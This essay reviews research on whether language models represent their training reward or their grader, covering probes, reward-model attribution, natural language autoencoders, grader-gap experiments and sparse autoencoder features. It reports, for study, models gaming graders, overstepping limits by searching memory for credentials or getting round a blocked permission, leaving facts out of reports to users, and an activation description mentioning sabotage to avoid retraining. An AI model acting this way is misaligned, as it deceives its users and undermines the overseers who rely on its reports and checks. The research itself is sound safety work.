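Xu and colleagues use the name "dopamine neurons" for coordinates that predict the temporal-difference error during reasoning, by analogy with brain cells that release more dopamine when a reward is better than expected and less when it is worse. They split each answer into paragraphs, had the model finish the answer several times from the end of each paragraph, and used the share of correct answers as the value at that point. If 30% of continuations succeed before a paragraph and 80% after it, the error is about +0.5. They trained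 a second probe to predict this error from the paragraph's average activation, and pruning again left a small set of coordinates.

In the examples the paper plots, one coordinate in layer 5 jumps when the model finds a key step and dips when it makes a mistake. The overall relationship is weaker. Averaged over all layers of the 7B model, the rank correlation between predicted and measured errors was 0.28 when the researchers excluded paragraphs with an error of 0.3 or less, and 0.15 with a cut-off of 0.1.

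The probe is still useful for guiding a search. In one test, three models wrote four candidates for each new paragraph. Using the probe to choose among them gave an average accuracy of 72.3% on MATH500, compared with 66.1% for choosing at random.

The same experiment tested a way to read reward from a policy without a probe. If reinforcement learning penalises a policy for moving away from its starting point π₀, the best possible policy is proportional to π₀ exp(r/β), where β sets the strength of the penalty. Rearranging gives

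r = β log(π/π₀) + a constant that depends only on the prompt.

In theory, then, the outputs that training made more likely are the ones it rewarded. Choosing paragraphs by this log ratio gave an average accuracy of 63.5%, worse than choosing at random. The formula assumes perfect optimisation and applies to whole answers, so its failure on single paragraphs doesn't mean that training had no detectable effect on the probabilities.

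### When is a right answer the same as reward?

The value probe predicts whether an answer will be right. That prediction matches the training reward only if training rewarded right answers, as it did for the Qwen 2.5 models. Xu and colleagues also found value neurons in general chat models such as Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-3.5-mini, where r is a label the researchers assigned for the study. In those models, the probe may measure confidence, as the value axis seems to.

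A flawed grader would separate correctness from reward. If a policy calls sys.exit(0) and the test program counts that as a pass, the answer is wrong but the reward is 1. As the policy starts to write the command, a signal for correctness should fall and a signal for reward should rise. The benchmarks that Xu and colleagues used contain no deliberate conflicts between the two, so their results can't show whether the value neurons carry a signal for correctness or for reward.

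*Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (Choi, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) uses a linear probe to estimate expected reward on the same reward that trains the policy. The probe reads the policy's activations near the end of the prompt and near the end of its reasoning, along with measures of the policy's uncertainty about each next token. From one attempt at a problem, it predicts the average reward of other attempts at the same problem. This estimate takes little compute and is subtracted from each answer's reward, in place of GRPO's group average, so it helps set the size of each update to the policy. With Qwen3-4B, the method averaged 58.1 on 17 benchmarks, compared with 56.8 for a leading variant of GRPO.

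The probe stayed accurate throughout training, but the researchers kept refitting it, so the direction it used may have changed. It is also unclear how much the probe detects that simpler measures would miss. In a test on mathematics, activations from the reasoning correlated at 0.82 with the policy's observed success rate, while the policy's average uncertainty about the next token, a single number, correlated at 0.78. Much of what the probe reads may be the policy's uncertainty on hard problems.

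### How much does the prompt give away?

Activations from the prompt alone did worse in that test, with a correlation of 0.57. Some of that success may come from the kind of problem in the prompt, which a probe can detect even if the network doesn't estimate reward. Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026) provide the best available evidence of how well reward can be predicted without such an estimate, in *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*. They had five chat models answer 4,000 prompts 32 times each, scored the answers with three reward models, and averaged the scores for each prompt and chat model. They then tried to predict the averages with a linear model using only a text embedding, a list of 1,024 numbers that a separate, general-purpose network computes from the prompt.

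The table shows the R² on new prompts, as a range across the five chat models. A negative value means the predictions were worse than always guessing the average.

| Reward model | All prompts | Coding | Mathematics | Following instructions | General chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | 0.46 to 0.59 | 0.26 to 0.50 | 0.19 to 0.34 | 0.23 to 0.27 | 0.39 to 0.49 |
| GRM-2B | 0.29 to 0.45 | 0.51 to 0.61 | −0.21 to 0.18 | 0.09 to 0.19 | 0.24 to 0.30 |
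| InternLM | 0.22 to 0.44 | 0.17 to 0.36 | 0.02 to 0.12 | −0.14 to 0.06 | 0.15 to 0.25 |

The embedding contains nothing from the chat models' activations, yet it predicts up to 59% of the variation in expected reward. A probe on a policy that reached an R² of 0.5 across mixed prompts would therefore be weak evidence of an internal reward estimate, unless it predicted better than an embedding on the same prompts and the same reward. Choi and colleagues' correlation of 0.57 corresponds to an R² of at most 0.32, within the range that embeddings reached for mathematics with the OpenAssistant model. The two studies used different rewards, so their results aren't directly comparable, but Choi and colleagues didn't include an embedding among the inputs they compared.

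Hasanaliyev and colleagues were surprised that embeddings did so well, because a standard reward model learns only from comparisons between answers to the same prompt. Its training loss depends on r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂), so adding any amount c(x) to all the scores for prompt x leaves the loss unchanged. The researchers suggest that reward models may end up with a common scale across prompts because they are trained on many prompts with only a few answers each.

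This offset matters when looking for training reward in a policy, because GRPO removes c(x) by subtracting the average score for each prompt. Suppose a reward model gives two answers to prompt A scores of 5.1 and 4.9, and two answers to prompt B scores of −2.9 and −3.1. A probe that outputs 5 for A and −3 for B explains over 99.9% of the variation in the four scores. But GRPO would train only on the differences within each prompt, and the probe predicts none of those. A better test is whether a probe can predict which of several answers to the same prompt will score highest.

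The embeddings predict more than offsets, however. An offset is the same for every chat model, so it can't affect which of them scores best on a prompt. Hasanaliyev and colleagues used the embeddings' predictions to send each prompt to a suitable chat model, which gave a better balance of score and cost than using any one model for every prompt.

Comparisons between responses can mislead too. According to *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), the more similar a policy's late-layer activations are for two responses, the closer their reward-model scores tend to be. Almost any language model would show this pattern, because similar texts produce similar activations and usually deserve similar scores.

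### The score direction in a reward model

The linear layer at the end of a reward model gives the score an exact direction, w:

r = w·h + b,

where h is the final activation at the last token, and w and b are learned weights. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, built a set of interpretability tools around w. Since h is a sum of what each part of the network has added, the score can be split into contributions from each layer's attention and each layer's MLP (the part of a layer that processes tokens one at a time). This calculation is called linear attribution.

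Nadaf used attribution to measure how much each component contributes directly to the score in two reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, each with 32 layers. In Skywork, the last three MLPs were usually among the ten largest contributors. Nadaf also measured each component's causal effect by patching, which meant running the model on a preferred answer, replacing one component's activations with those from a rejected answer to the same prompt, and measuring the change in score. The rank correlation between attribution and patching effect averaged −0.26 in Skywork and −0.03 in ArmoRM, so attribution did not predict causal importance in either model. In one Skywork example, the last MLP had the largest direct contribution, 5.6 points, but the first MLP had the largest patching effect, 30.3 points. The first MLP adds little to the score directly, but every later layer depends on its output.

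These averages come from only three pairs of answers per model, one each for helpfulness, correctness and safety, and Nadaf warns against treating the individual figures as general. Still, the example shows that a component's alignment with w can be a poor guide to its causal importance, even when w is known exactly. Researchers studying a policy must estimate the direction, so they have even more reason to run causal tests.

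Nadaf also compared w in Skywork with directions for six concepts. The cosine was 0.26 for confidence and 0.25 for hedging, although these concepts are near opposites. The concept directions may therefore share a component unrelated to the concepts. Adding each direction to the activations raised the score, and the rise per unit was 2.8 to 2.9 times the cosine for all six. Under the formula for r, this ratio would be constant if the six vectors have equal length and are added at the final layer. In that case, the steering results would add no information beyond the cosines.

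### Translating the direction into the policy

The cosine between a reward model's w and a direction in the policy is meaningless if the networks come from different model families, because their coordinates don't correspond. If both started from the same base model, the cosine is still hard to interpret, because they were then trained separately and the same coordinate may carry different information in each. The reward model's final activations are also used to produce a score, while the policy's are used to choose the next token. The policy may hold its information about quality in an earlier layer or along another direction.

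A valid comparison needs a map between the networks. A researcher can run both on the same texts, record the policy's activation p and the reward model's final activation h at the same token, and fit a matrix A and a vector c so that h ≈ Ap + c. Then

r ≈ w·(Ap + c) + b = (Aᵀw)·p + constant,

and Aᵀw is the score direction in the policy's coordinates. Suppose each network has two coordinates that carry the same two quantities, but in the opposite order. If w is (1, 0), then Aᵀw is (0, 1). The cosine between them is 0, although the policy encodes the score perfectly.

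A could fit well even if the policy learned nothing about the score from training. With 4,096 dimensions in each network, A has nearly 17 million entries and can overfit, so the researcher has to test it on new prompts. Any capable language model also encodes the tone, topic and accuracy of a text, and A could reconstruct the score from those features. The researcher should therefore fit a second map from the base model's activations. If the base model predicts the score equally well, reinforcement learning didn't add the information. The researcher could then steer the policy along Aᵀw and check whether its new answers score higher than when it is steered equally far along control directions.

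*Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (Sinha, Garg and colleagues, 2026) uses crosscoders to compare tuned models with the models they were tuned from. A crosscoder is a variant of the sparse autoencoder that learns from two models at once. It gives each feature one direction in each model, so researchers can see whether the feature has rotated or weakened. Neither this study nor Nadaf's, which covered only reward models, connects a policy to the reward model that trained it.

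### Feedback signals in tuned policies

An early attempt avoided the mapping problem by probing the tuned policy directly. Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, used PPO to train three small models, with 70 to 160 million parameters, to continue film reviews in a positive tone. The reward came from a list of words that people had rated from −4 to +4, such as "great" at 3.1 and "bad" at −2.5, so the researchers knew each word's reward. They used the term "learned feedback patterns" for activation patterns that a model acquires in this kind of training and that help it do well.

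The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the five MLP layers that had changed most, then trained a probe on the resulting features to predict how far activations moved when a word such as "great" or "awful" replaced "okay". A distance has no sign, so they added a minus sign for the negative words. The probe gave 76% to 92% of words the correct sign, but this is weak evidence about reward because its training labels already contained the sign.

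The probe did poorly on the more demanding test of whether its output followed the size of the ratings. The rank correlation was 0.09 in Pythia-160m (p = 0.014), and 0.04 and 0.02 in the other two models, where it was not statistically significant. Removing features that GPT-4 had judged relevant to the task lowered the average reward by 13% in Pythia-160m, by 5% in Pythia-70m and not at all in GPT-Neo-125m.

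Marks and colleagues also used DPO to make models more helpful or more toxic, and their probes sorted positive from negative texts with at least 99.8% accuracy. Another language model had written those texts to be more or less harmful, so a detector of harmful wording could have done as well. Probing the models before tuning would have shown how much of this accuracy came from the feedback, but the team's reported baseline for its rating test is a probe with random weights.

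Sinha and colleagues compared three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters before and after tuning them with six methods. They trained probes to tell which of two answers a dataset marks as preferred. The probes already worked before tuning. PPO left their performance about the same, GRPO improved it, and DPO made it worse in two of the three models. The models were already chat models before this tuning, so earlier post-training may have supplied some of the information the probes used. The lack of change under PPO is also hard to interpret because the models' scores on a general chat benchmark hardly changed either, so the training may have been too light to change much inside them.

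## Do models represent their grader, and does that change what they do?

The previous section covered probes for a score. A model may also represent whether there is a grader, what it checks and what it is likely to miss. The grading hypothesis requires only this, not an estimate of the model's own reward. Researchers need access to a training run to see how such beliefs develop, so most of the evidence comes from AI companies. Much of it is in the system cards, or technical reports, that Anthropic publishes with its Claude models.

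### How often do models mention a grader?

Recent Claude models often write about a grader that the prompt hasn't mentioned. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, describes using Claude Opus 4.8 to read transcripts from the model's reinforcement learning. Opus flagged transcripts in which the model reasoned about a grader or a reward, unless the prompt had described the grading. At the start of training, it flagged a majority of the longer agentic coding episodes, in which the model uses tools to work through a programming task. The rate changed little after that.

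A flat rate suggests that this run of reinforcement learning didn't create the habit. The model's pretraining data already included text about graders, and earlier post-training may have contributed too. But each point on the researchers' chart combines data from a sixth of the run, which would hide a quick rise at the start. In environments meant to make the model aligned, honest and harmless, the rate was much lower, about 5% at the end of training.

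Anthropic doesn't think the model was gaming its grader in most of the flagged episodes. In a separate check on a large family of agentic coding environments, the model earned reward by cheating in about 0.06% of episodes, where cheating meant getting answers, reference solutions or hidden tests from outside the task's own materials. If reward reinforced talk of graders in these environments, it must have done so mainly in episodes without this kind of cheating.

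Grader awareness overlaps with evaluation awareness, the recognition that a situation is a test, but a test outside training has no reward attached. The newest figures are for evaluation awareness and come from the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, as reported in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). A judge found that in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1, the model's internal states represented the situation as a test and this shaped a concrete choice. These transcripts come from simulated scenarios, many of them designed to tempt a model into misbehaving, so the percentages don't measure how often models are aware of a grader in training. cheema objects that the card offers little estimate of how the awareness changes behaviour, or in which direction.

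### Translating activations into words

A transcript contains only what the model wrote, so Anthropic's researchers use a natural language autoencoder (NLA) to look for beliefs that stay out of the text. An ordinary autoencoder compresses its input into a short list of numbers and learns to rebuild the input from that list. An NLA uses a short text instead of the list. One part of the NLA, the activation verbaliser, takes the activation at one token and writes a description of it.

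Unlike a linear probe, which gives a number for a concept the researcher chose beforehand, an NLA can describe something nobody thought to look for. It can also express a relation between ideas, such as a grader being unlikely to notice a mistake. In an example from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the model was auditing expenses and found that several overlapping rules applied to one receipt, so adding the charges would count it twice. It wrote in its reasoning that it would include both charges and note the overlap. The NLA's descriptions of the same tokens included "maybe the grader is lenient" and "the grader likely won't care", although neither the prompt nor the model's text had mentioned a grader. The final report gave the double-counted total without a note.

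In another case, an early snapshot of Mythos 5.1 spent many simulated months talking with a user who had become dependent on it. It behaved well, declining to make major decisions for the user and suggesting a therapist. The NLA described one of its activations as a "reward-model scoring example", although nobody in the conversation had mentioned scores. No published description comes closer to naming the source of training reward. But both examples come from a set of transcripts, most of which Anthropic's monitoring had flagged as concerning, and an AI investigator had searched the set for mismatches between activations and text. The examples therefore show what an NLA can find, but they are weak evidence of how common such cases are.

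NLAs can also confabulate, filling in plausible details that the activation may not contain. In the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic describes a simulated conversation about whether the model would consent to retraining. The model calmly declined and said it would not sabotage anything, but the NLA's descriptions included "weighing sabotage to avoid its own dissolution of awareness". Anthropic warns against taking this as the model's real attitude, because the conversation was about autonomy and retraining, and the NLA may have picked up ideas associated with that subject.

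When an NLA description is false, it can be hard to tell whether the description is wrong or accurately reflects a false belief in the model. When Mythos 5 ended a search after a single step, the NLA description mentioned an exhausted token budget, though the model had 2.43 million tokens left. Anthropic interprets this as the model wrongly associating the situation with running out of tokens, but the description could also have been wrong about the model. The same difficulty applies to graders. An activation on a line of test code may contain information about graders because graders use such code, even if the model doesn't represent that its own work will be graded.

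### Silent grader awareness in Claude Opus 4.8

The system card for Claude Opus 4.8 gives Anthropic's first published estimate of how often a model reasons about its grader during training. Researchers sampled tens of thousands of episodes from across the model's reinforcement learning and recorded middle-layer activations at 50 random tokens of the model's text in each. An NLA described these activations, and a Claude-based classifier judged whether each description reflected reasoning about a grader or a marking rubric.

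In about 5% of episodes, the pipeline found grader awareness that was unprompted and that the model did not put into words. It appeared on ordinary code, unrelated reasoning and messages to the user. A second classifier found exploitative awareness, in which the model adapts its behaviour to game the grader instead of doing the task as intended, in 0.5% of all sampled episodes. That 0.5% also includes episodes whose prompts mentioned grading, so dividing it by the 5% would not give the share of unprompted, unspoken awareness that was exploitative.

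The true share of episodes with grader awareness could be higher or lower than 5%. Suppose one flagged token is enough to count an episode. If every episode contained grader awareness at one token in a thousand, sampling 50 tokens from each would detect it in 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 4.9%, of episodes. The result would be the same if no episode contained any, but the NLA and the classifier together made one false detection per thousand tokens. Other early experiments give Anthropic some confidence that the awareness isn't just an artifact of the NLA. Anthropic also thinks 5% could be an underestimate, and doesn't trust the pipeline to give precise rates.

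One critic of the card argues that the results fit several different situations. If the descriptions reflect real reasoning about graders, then monitoring a model's written reasoning misses much of it. If they only reflect ideas associated with graders, then the tool meant to catch what monitoring misses is unreliable. The awareness of graders could also be real and mostly harmless, with no guarantee that it will stay harmless in more capable models. The critic sees no easy way to decide between these. Anthropic was somewhat reassured that Opus 4.8 is poor at controlling what its written reasoning contains. That is evidence against deliberate concealment, but reasoning can also be missing from the text without the model hiding it.

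The critic also worries that the judges are too similar to the model they judge. Claude Opus 4.7, from the same family, summarised training transcripts and scored some evaluations of its successor. Anthropic had tested whether it gives higher scores when told that Claude wrote the work, but two related models could make the same mistakes without any favouritism. The same concern applies to the NLA pipeline, where a Claude-based classifier determined which descriptions counted. Human labels on a random sample of descriptions, or a judge model from another company, would give a better estimate of the error rate.

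### Where the awareness appeared in Mythos 5

Anthropic studied the question in much more detail for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The researchers analysed another version of the model, which differs from the released Mythos 5 in ways that could change the results. They examined only coding environments and sorted them by the risk that the model would exploit a language-model grader. In the high-risk environments, part of the reward depends on how such a grader judges the model's behaviour.

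The sampling was similar to that for Opus 4.8, with 50 random tokens per episode. This time, a Claude model reviewed each transcript again, using a summary of the environment and the text around the flagged tokens to decide whether to count it. The researchers distinguished nominal awareness, in which the model only registers that a grader exists, from exploitative awareness, in which it considers how the grader will interpret its actions. Most cases were nominal. Both kinds were much more common in the high-risk environments, and exploitative awareness occurred almost only there.

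Another example in the card shows what the exploitative kind can look like. A coding agent worked in a repository whose version history contained the reference solution, and nothing in the task forbade looking at it. The model used the solution, and in its written reasoning it justified a choice as sensible engineering. At that point, the NLA described reasoning that had to look like good practice and not just like matching the grader. The final report to the user didn't mention the reference solution.

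#### A check with contrastive pairs

Because NLAs can confabulate, the researchers repeated the measurement with directions built from pairs of short prompts. One prompt in each pair was "The Assistant is writing code:". The other added that this was a training episode, or that a grader would mark the code for correctness or style, or that the assistant was using a style that exploits a language model acting as judge. Subtracting the activations at the final colon gives a direction v. For each sampled token, the score is then

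s = cos(h − h̄, v),

where h̄ is the mean of all the activations collected, which the researchers subtract to remove what nearly all activations share.

Scores were higher in the high-risk environments than in the low-risk ones. Within the high-risk environments, they were also higher on the transcripts the NLA pipeline had flagged. The second comparison is more useful because it holds the type of environment fixed. But both methods used the same activations at the same tokens, so anything that made a token look related to grading, such as a comment about tests or code style, could have affected both.

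The card gives a reason to expect only loose agreement. The researchers measured evaluation awareness in audit transcripts with an NLA and with contrastive probes, and the correlations between measures were positive but small. They suggest that the methods may capture different aspects of awareness, or that some of them are noisy. They also tried to find grader awareness with sparse autoencoders and failed. They suspect that their autoencoders had no suitable features or that their way of interpreting features was inadequate, perhaps because grader awareness combines several simpler concepts.

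#### A rise during training

The researchers also compared snapshots from different stages of training. In the high-risk environments, nominal and exploitative awareness both rose over training, and nominal awareness rose more. A measure that doesn't use activations also rose. For this measure, a monitor searched the model's written reasoning for references to guidelines or instructions that weren't in the task. The monitor flagged far fewer episodes than the NLA did.

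This rise differs from the flat rate in Mythos 5.1, but the results don't conflict, since they come from different models and the later one counts only what the model wrote. Each snapshot also wrote its own episodes, so the rise may reflect a change in the text and not in the network's response to it, a distinction made explicit in the Price equation.

### What happens when researchers suppress it?

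So far the evidence is correlational. To test whether grader awareness affects behaviour, the researchers steered the model away from it in a random sample of the high-risk environments. They used three contrastive directions: one for code that will be graded, one for exploiting a language-model judge, and one for using a style that exploits such a judge. They steered against these directions at every layer, weakly enough that output quality barely dropped. As a control, they used a direction derived from two sentences, one about a train arriving at a station and the other about a train leaving it.

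They then measured three habits in the model's messages to users:

- flagging minor decisions as judgement calls
- "virtue signalling" about its own conduct
- declaring that it had followed the user's instructions

Steering against grader awareness made all three less common. It also lowered the behavioural reward, the part of the training reward that depends on how the grader judges the model's behaviour. The most specific of the three directions lowered this reward the most. Steering seemed to change how the model presented its solutions much more than the solutions themselves, though the researchers didn't measure other effects.

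The results fit well with the obvious explanation, that the grader rewarded these habits and that representing a grader made the model produce them. But the fall in reward could have other causes, such as small losses in quality that the researchers didn't notice. A single control is also a weak baseline. In the card's parallel experiment on evaluation awareness, five control directions had effects on misaligned behaviour that were comparable to or smaller than that of the direction with the clearest effect. Steering a model along a meaningless direction can therefore change its behaviour even when its output still looks coherent.

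The researchers next looked for this awareness in real use and found little of it in transcripts of Anthropic staff using the model, so something about the training environments must evoke it. They then made training prompts look more like real use by rewriting the user's message and adding parts of the software that surrounds the model in deployment. The table compares these edits with steering.

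| Change | The habits of presentation | Reward | Grader awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering against grader awareness | Less common | Lower | Suppressed directly |
| Making training prompts look like real use | Less common | Lower | Only modestly lower |

Such a modest drop in grader awareness would be unlikely to change the habits much if they depended on awareness alone, so the model must also respond to other features of training prompts. Anthropic draws the same conclusion and doesn't consider the results a cause for concern about the model's alignment. But it notes that strong grader awareness could make a model behave differently in deployment than in training, because a habit tied to the presence of a grader may not appear without one.

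The researchers did not run the opposite experiment of steering the model towards grader awareness to see whether it exploits its graders more. They acknowledge that this would directly test whether the awareness encourages misbehaviour. The published result covers only mild habits, some of which are not clearly desirable.

This is still some of the most relevant evidence on whether prompts and training reward involve the same representations. The directions came from single-sentence prompts about grading, and steering the model against them lowered the reward that a training grader gave. So a representation that a prompt can evoke also supports behaviour that training rewarded. This resembles the steering test described earlier, except that the prompts mention a grader and offer no points.

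The result fits the grading hypothesis best. If reinforcement learning strengthened an association between "something will judge this code" and phrases such as "I followed your instructions exactly", suppressing the idea of a judge would make those phrases less likely and lower the reward, even if the model never estimated its score. A reward variable would have to rise and fall with the expected score, but these directions were built from the presence of a grader or an attempt to exploit one, not from a comparison of good and bad marks. The card doesn't report whether an offer of points moves activations along these directions.

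### When a stated rule overrides the user

Højmark and colleagues studied the problem through models' behaviour. In their example, the model was explicitly asked for an odd number but answered 4 because stray metadata described a "grader" that rewarded even numbers.

The transcript doesn't show which representation caused the effect. The model might have estimated that 4 would score higher than 3. It might also have treated the metadata as an instruction from someone with more authority than the user, with the word "grader" only signaling that authority. One way to check would be to attribute the same preference for even numbers to something that can't score the output, such as a program that logs it.

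A recent experiment illustrates why Højmark and colleagues distrust such prompts as a systematic measure. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to the prompt of an environment designed to tempt models into cheating, saying that it was part of a benchmark measuring how agents behave. Claude Fable 5.2 then took the shortcut in 7% of attempts, down from 34%, while Fable 5.1 only dropped from 57% to 53%. The older model may have doubted the line, failed to connect it with cheating, or not cared. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

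Fable 5.2 cheated less when given a line about measurement. It may have behaved better because it expected a check on its conduct, or because it took the line as a reminder of what people want. Models sometimes decline to exploit a grader even without such a line. When Anthropic audited transcripts from dangerous-capability tests of Opus 5, it found 16 in which the model had discovered a way to score more points and decided not to use it. Its reasons were that this would be gaming the test or a hack, or that the extra points would be meaningless given the purpose of the task.

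### Changing what a model believes about its grader

To avoid relying on the prompt, Højmark and colleagues put the belief into the model's weights. They used synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on invented papers, news articles and textbooks written as though some claim were true. The documents might describe graders that reward list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python, over ordinary for-loops.

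If the model then writes more list comprehensions, it may be trying to please the grader. But it may also have inferred that users like them too, or the training may simply have brought list comprehensions to mind. The researchers therefore set the grader against another authority. In the documents for one copy of the model, the grader prefers comprehensions and the developer's leadership prefers for-loops. A second copy of the same model gets documents with the preferences swapped. If f is the use of comprehensions, G the grader and D the other authority, the measure is

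grader gap = rate_f(G prefers f, D prefers not-f) − rate_f(G prefers not-f, D prefers f).

The rate is how often a copy's code uses comprehensions as opposed to for-loops. The table gives invented numbers for four kinds of model.

| The model | Comprehensions when the grader prefers them | Comprehensions when leadership prefers them | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly follows the grader | 80% | 20% | +60 points |
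| Mostly follows leadership | 20% | 80% | −60 points |
| Ignores both | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| Gives both equal weight | 50% | 50% | 0 |

Both copies read about comprehensions and for-loops, so any effect of familiarity should largely cancel out. The last two rows show a limitation. A gap of zero means only that the grader has no more influence than the other authority, and the model may still be influenced by both. Højmark and colleagues therefore paired the grader in turn with the user, the developer's leadership and, as a control unlikely to influence the model much, an invented European regulation.

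They applied the method to checkpoints from a run that trained OpenAI's o3 for capabilities, without safety training. The tests used three neutral features of coding style. The gap in the grader's favour tended to grow from early to late checkpoints, while the gaps in pairings without the grader stayed small and changed less. So training didn't just make the model more obedient to anyone with a stated preference.

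The effect extended to honesty. In one test, a model must promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds that it can't finish the task without it. In another, it faces bad consequences unless it falsifies reports to a regulator. The documents described either graders that reward finishing the task by any means and leadership that wants honesty, or the reverse. The early checkpoint behaved much the same whichever version it had learned, while the late checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on the version. A model like this could pass an honesty test because it infers that the test rewards honesty, then behave differently once it thinks the grading has changed.

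To validate the method, Højmark and colleagues tested it on models with known dispositions. Redwood Research had trained a version of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to hack its rewards. On the comprehension feature, its average grader gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The gap changed far less in a version of Kimi K2.5 that Redwood judged to have taken up hacking less strongly. The researchers also trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, one to flatter the user, one to flatter the grader and one to flatter OpenAI's leadership. In a test with short Python tasks, each copy sided with the authority it had been trained to flatter.

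The comparison with reward hackers is an imperfect check of the method, because a model can hack without seeking reward or seek reward without hacking. The three flattering copies are a better check because they have the disposition the method is meant to detect, but their training made it stronger and simpler than it is likely to be in an ordinary model. The unmodified gpt-oss-120b also has a gap of 33 points, so zero isn't the natural baseline. The method is most informative when it compares versions of one model, as in the o3 run.

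The grader gap is a causal measure, since the researchers changed the model's belief about its grader and observed its behaviour. But it doesn't show which internal mechanism produced that behaviour. A late o3 checkpoint could have acquired a variable for expected reward, which the documents then linked to one coding style or the other. Or training could have taught it a general rule to do what graders are known to like, which it applies using ordinary factual knowledge about graders. Either mechanism would produce the same gap. Højmark and colleagues' definition of reward-seeking also deliberately allows for different motives. A model may value the grader's approval for its own sake, or pursue it to protect another goal, for instance by avoiding changes to its weights.

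## What can sparse autoencoder features show about reward hacking?

Højmark and colleagues showed that a model's beliefs about its grader can change its behaviour, but they did not show how this happens inside the network. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are one way to investigate this, because they could reveal a feature for expected reward that nobody had thought to probe for. So far, researchers have mostly used SAEs to look for reward hacking, because they can read the transcript to check whether the model hacked.

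### How a feature gets its name

A researcher or a language model names an SAE feature by describing what the passages that activate it most have in common. The tokens that the feature makes more likely are further evidence of what it represents. Researchers can also start from a concept and look for features that match it. Anthropic did this for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, using pairs of texts that differed in concepts such as reward hacking, deception and distress.

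Suppose a researcher labels a feature "cheating" because it is most active on passages about students copying exam answers, and it later fires while a model edits a test file. The feature may be responding to a comment in the file that mentions cheating, or to code that looks like a cheat, such as an expected output pasted into an if-statement, even if the task allows this. Or the model may be representing its own action as cheating. The label is the same in all three cases, but the model has detected a hack only in the last.

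Suggestive features can also be hard to interpret. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes an exercise in which auditors tried to detect models that underperform on purpose. When the researchers tried SAEs afterwards, they found features that an auditor might have taken as weak evidence that a model was knowingly making errors or holding back. They still disagreed about whether SAEs would have helped the auditors.

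A feature that correctly marks an action as a hack may reflect only what the model knows. In their study of hacking in GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 3 Pro, Gerson and Aditya distinguish awareness that an exploit exists from motives, such as a desire for reward or a worry that cheating is wrong. The models played tic-tac-toe on a six-by-six board against a strong opponent. They gained 10 points for a win, lost 1 for any other result, and could buy a hint that gave the best next move. They had to read the game's code first, so they had a chance to notice how to cheat. As the price of hints rose, the models bought fewer and cheated more. They almost never bought a hint at 11 points, since winning would have left them with −1, the same as losing without one.

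Points in a prompt can affect whether some closed models hack, but researchers can't read those models' activations. In the open model gpt-oss-120b, hacking didn't depend on the points in this way. In an open model where it did, a feature that marked only the exploit should be about equally active however many points were at stake.

### Hacks during the training of Mythos Preview

Anthropic used its labelled features to monitor Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning. It sampled transcripts during training, found each feature's highest activation in each one, and flagged transcripts where that activation was above the 99th percentile of a reference set. About 1% of the reference transcripts exceed the threshold for any one feature, so with 50 independent features, about 40% would exceed at least one threshold. This makes the later filtering important. A Claude-based pipeline grouped the flagged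 transcripts and discarded groups in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction about it. Staff then reviewed the most worrying groups.

The table gives some episodes from this monitoring and from related studies of early versions of the model.

| What the model did | Labels of active features | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Searched the file system for grading criteria and found them | Strategic manipulation | The search commands themselves concerned grading |
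| Emptied files because a bug had left it without a deletion tool | Guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing | The result was a valid solution |
| Planned a way round a blocked permission setting | Evasion, secrecy, policy violation | Other readings suggest it saw the plan as legitimate |
| Submitted an answer it had been told not to look up | Cheating, privileged information, avoiding suspicion | Its written reasoning also discussed what would look plausible |
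| Deleted a test file after an instruction not to modify tests | Self-aware rule breaking | The instruction was in the prompt |

The "other readings" in the third row are descriptions from an activation verbaliser. Anthropic concludes that the features tracked the fact that the model was getting round a check, but not that it thought this was wrong.

In the fourth episode, no worrying features were active while the model wrote a database query that was too broad. Features for cheating and privileged information became active once the forbidden answer appeared in the results. The rule against looking had been in the prompt from the start, so a feature that responded only to the rule should have been active earlier. But a feature that only detected leaked answers in the text would have become active at the same point.

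The case of the deleted test is the most relevant to points offered in a prompt, because it happened during training and the prompt included the sentence "Most of your reward comes from making the failing tests pass". The model therefore read about a reward in an episode that also had a real one. Features for rule breaking were active when the model deleted the file. Anthropic found no SAE feature for grader awareness, although the verbaliser's output mentioned grading at about 10% of tokens. Anthropic didn't test whether that awareness affected what the model did.

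The feature whose label came closest to reward was a "reward-discovery" feature, which responds to phrases such as "jackpot". It was active in an episode with no obvious score, in which the model couldn't sign a code change and so searched a running program's memory for credentials. The feature became more active with each partial success. This fits the going-well hypothesis better than the hypothesis that the model has a variable specific to scoring.

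Anthropic also tracked emotion vectors, which are not SAE features but are similar to the vectors Han and colleagues compared with their axis. In one episode, the model was asked to prove an inequality that can't be proved. Activation of the "desperate" vector rose as the model repeatedly failed, then fell when it settled for proving only a trivial case in which the free variables were zero. Activation of the "hopeful" and "satisfied" vectors then rose as the model presented its incorrect proof.

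The "desperate" vector can also rise without a hack following. In another episode, a broken tool returned nothing 847 times. The vector rose, and the model ended by drafting an apology for being unable to answer. Positive emotion vectors, however, rose before destructive actions such as deleting files without permission. Steering towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" made these actions more common, apparently because the model deliberated less. So no single emotional state precedes misbehaviour in this model.

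### What happens when researchers turn a feature up?

Another feature, labelled "unsafe and risky code", was active in the episode with the credentials. Steering towards it made the search less common, because the model more often stopped and refused. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the feature promoted the behaviour. Steering away from it also made the search less common, but the model carried on by ordinary means. In other settings, moderate steering made the bad action more likely and stronger steering made it less likely.

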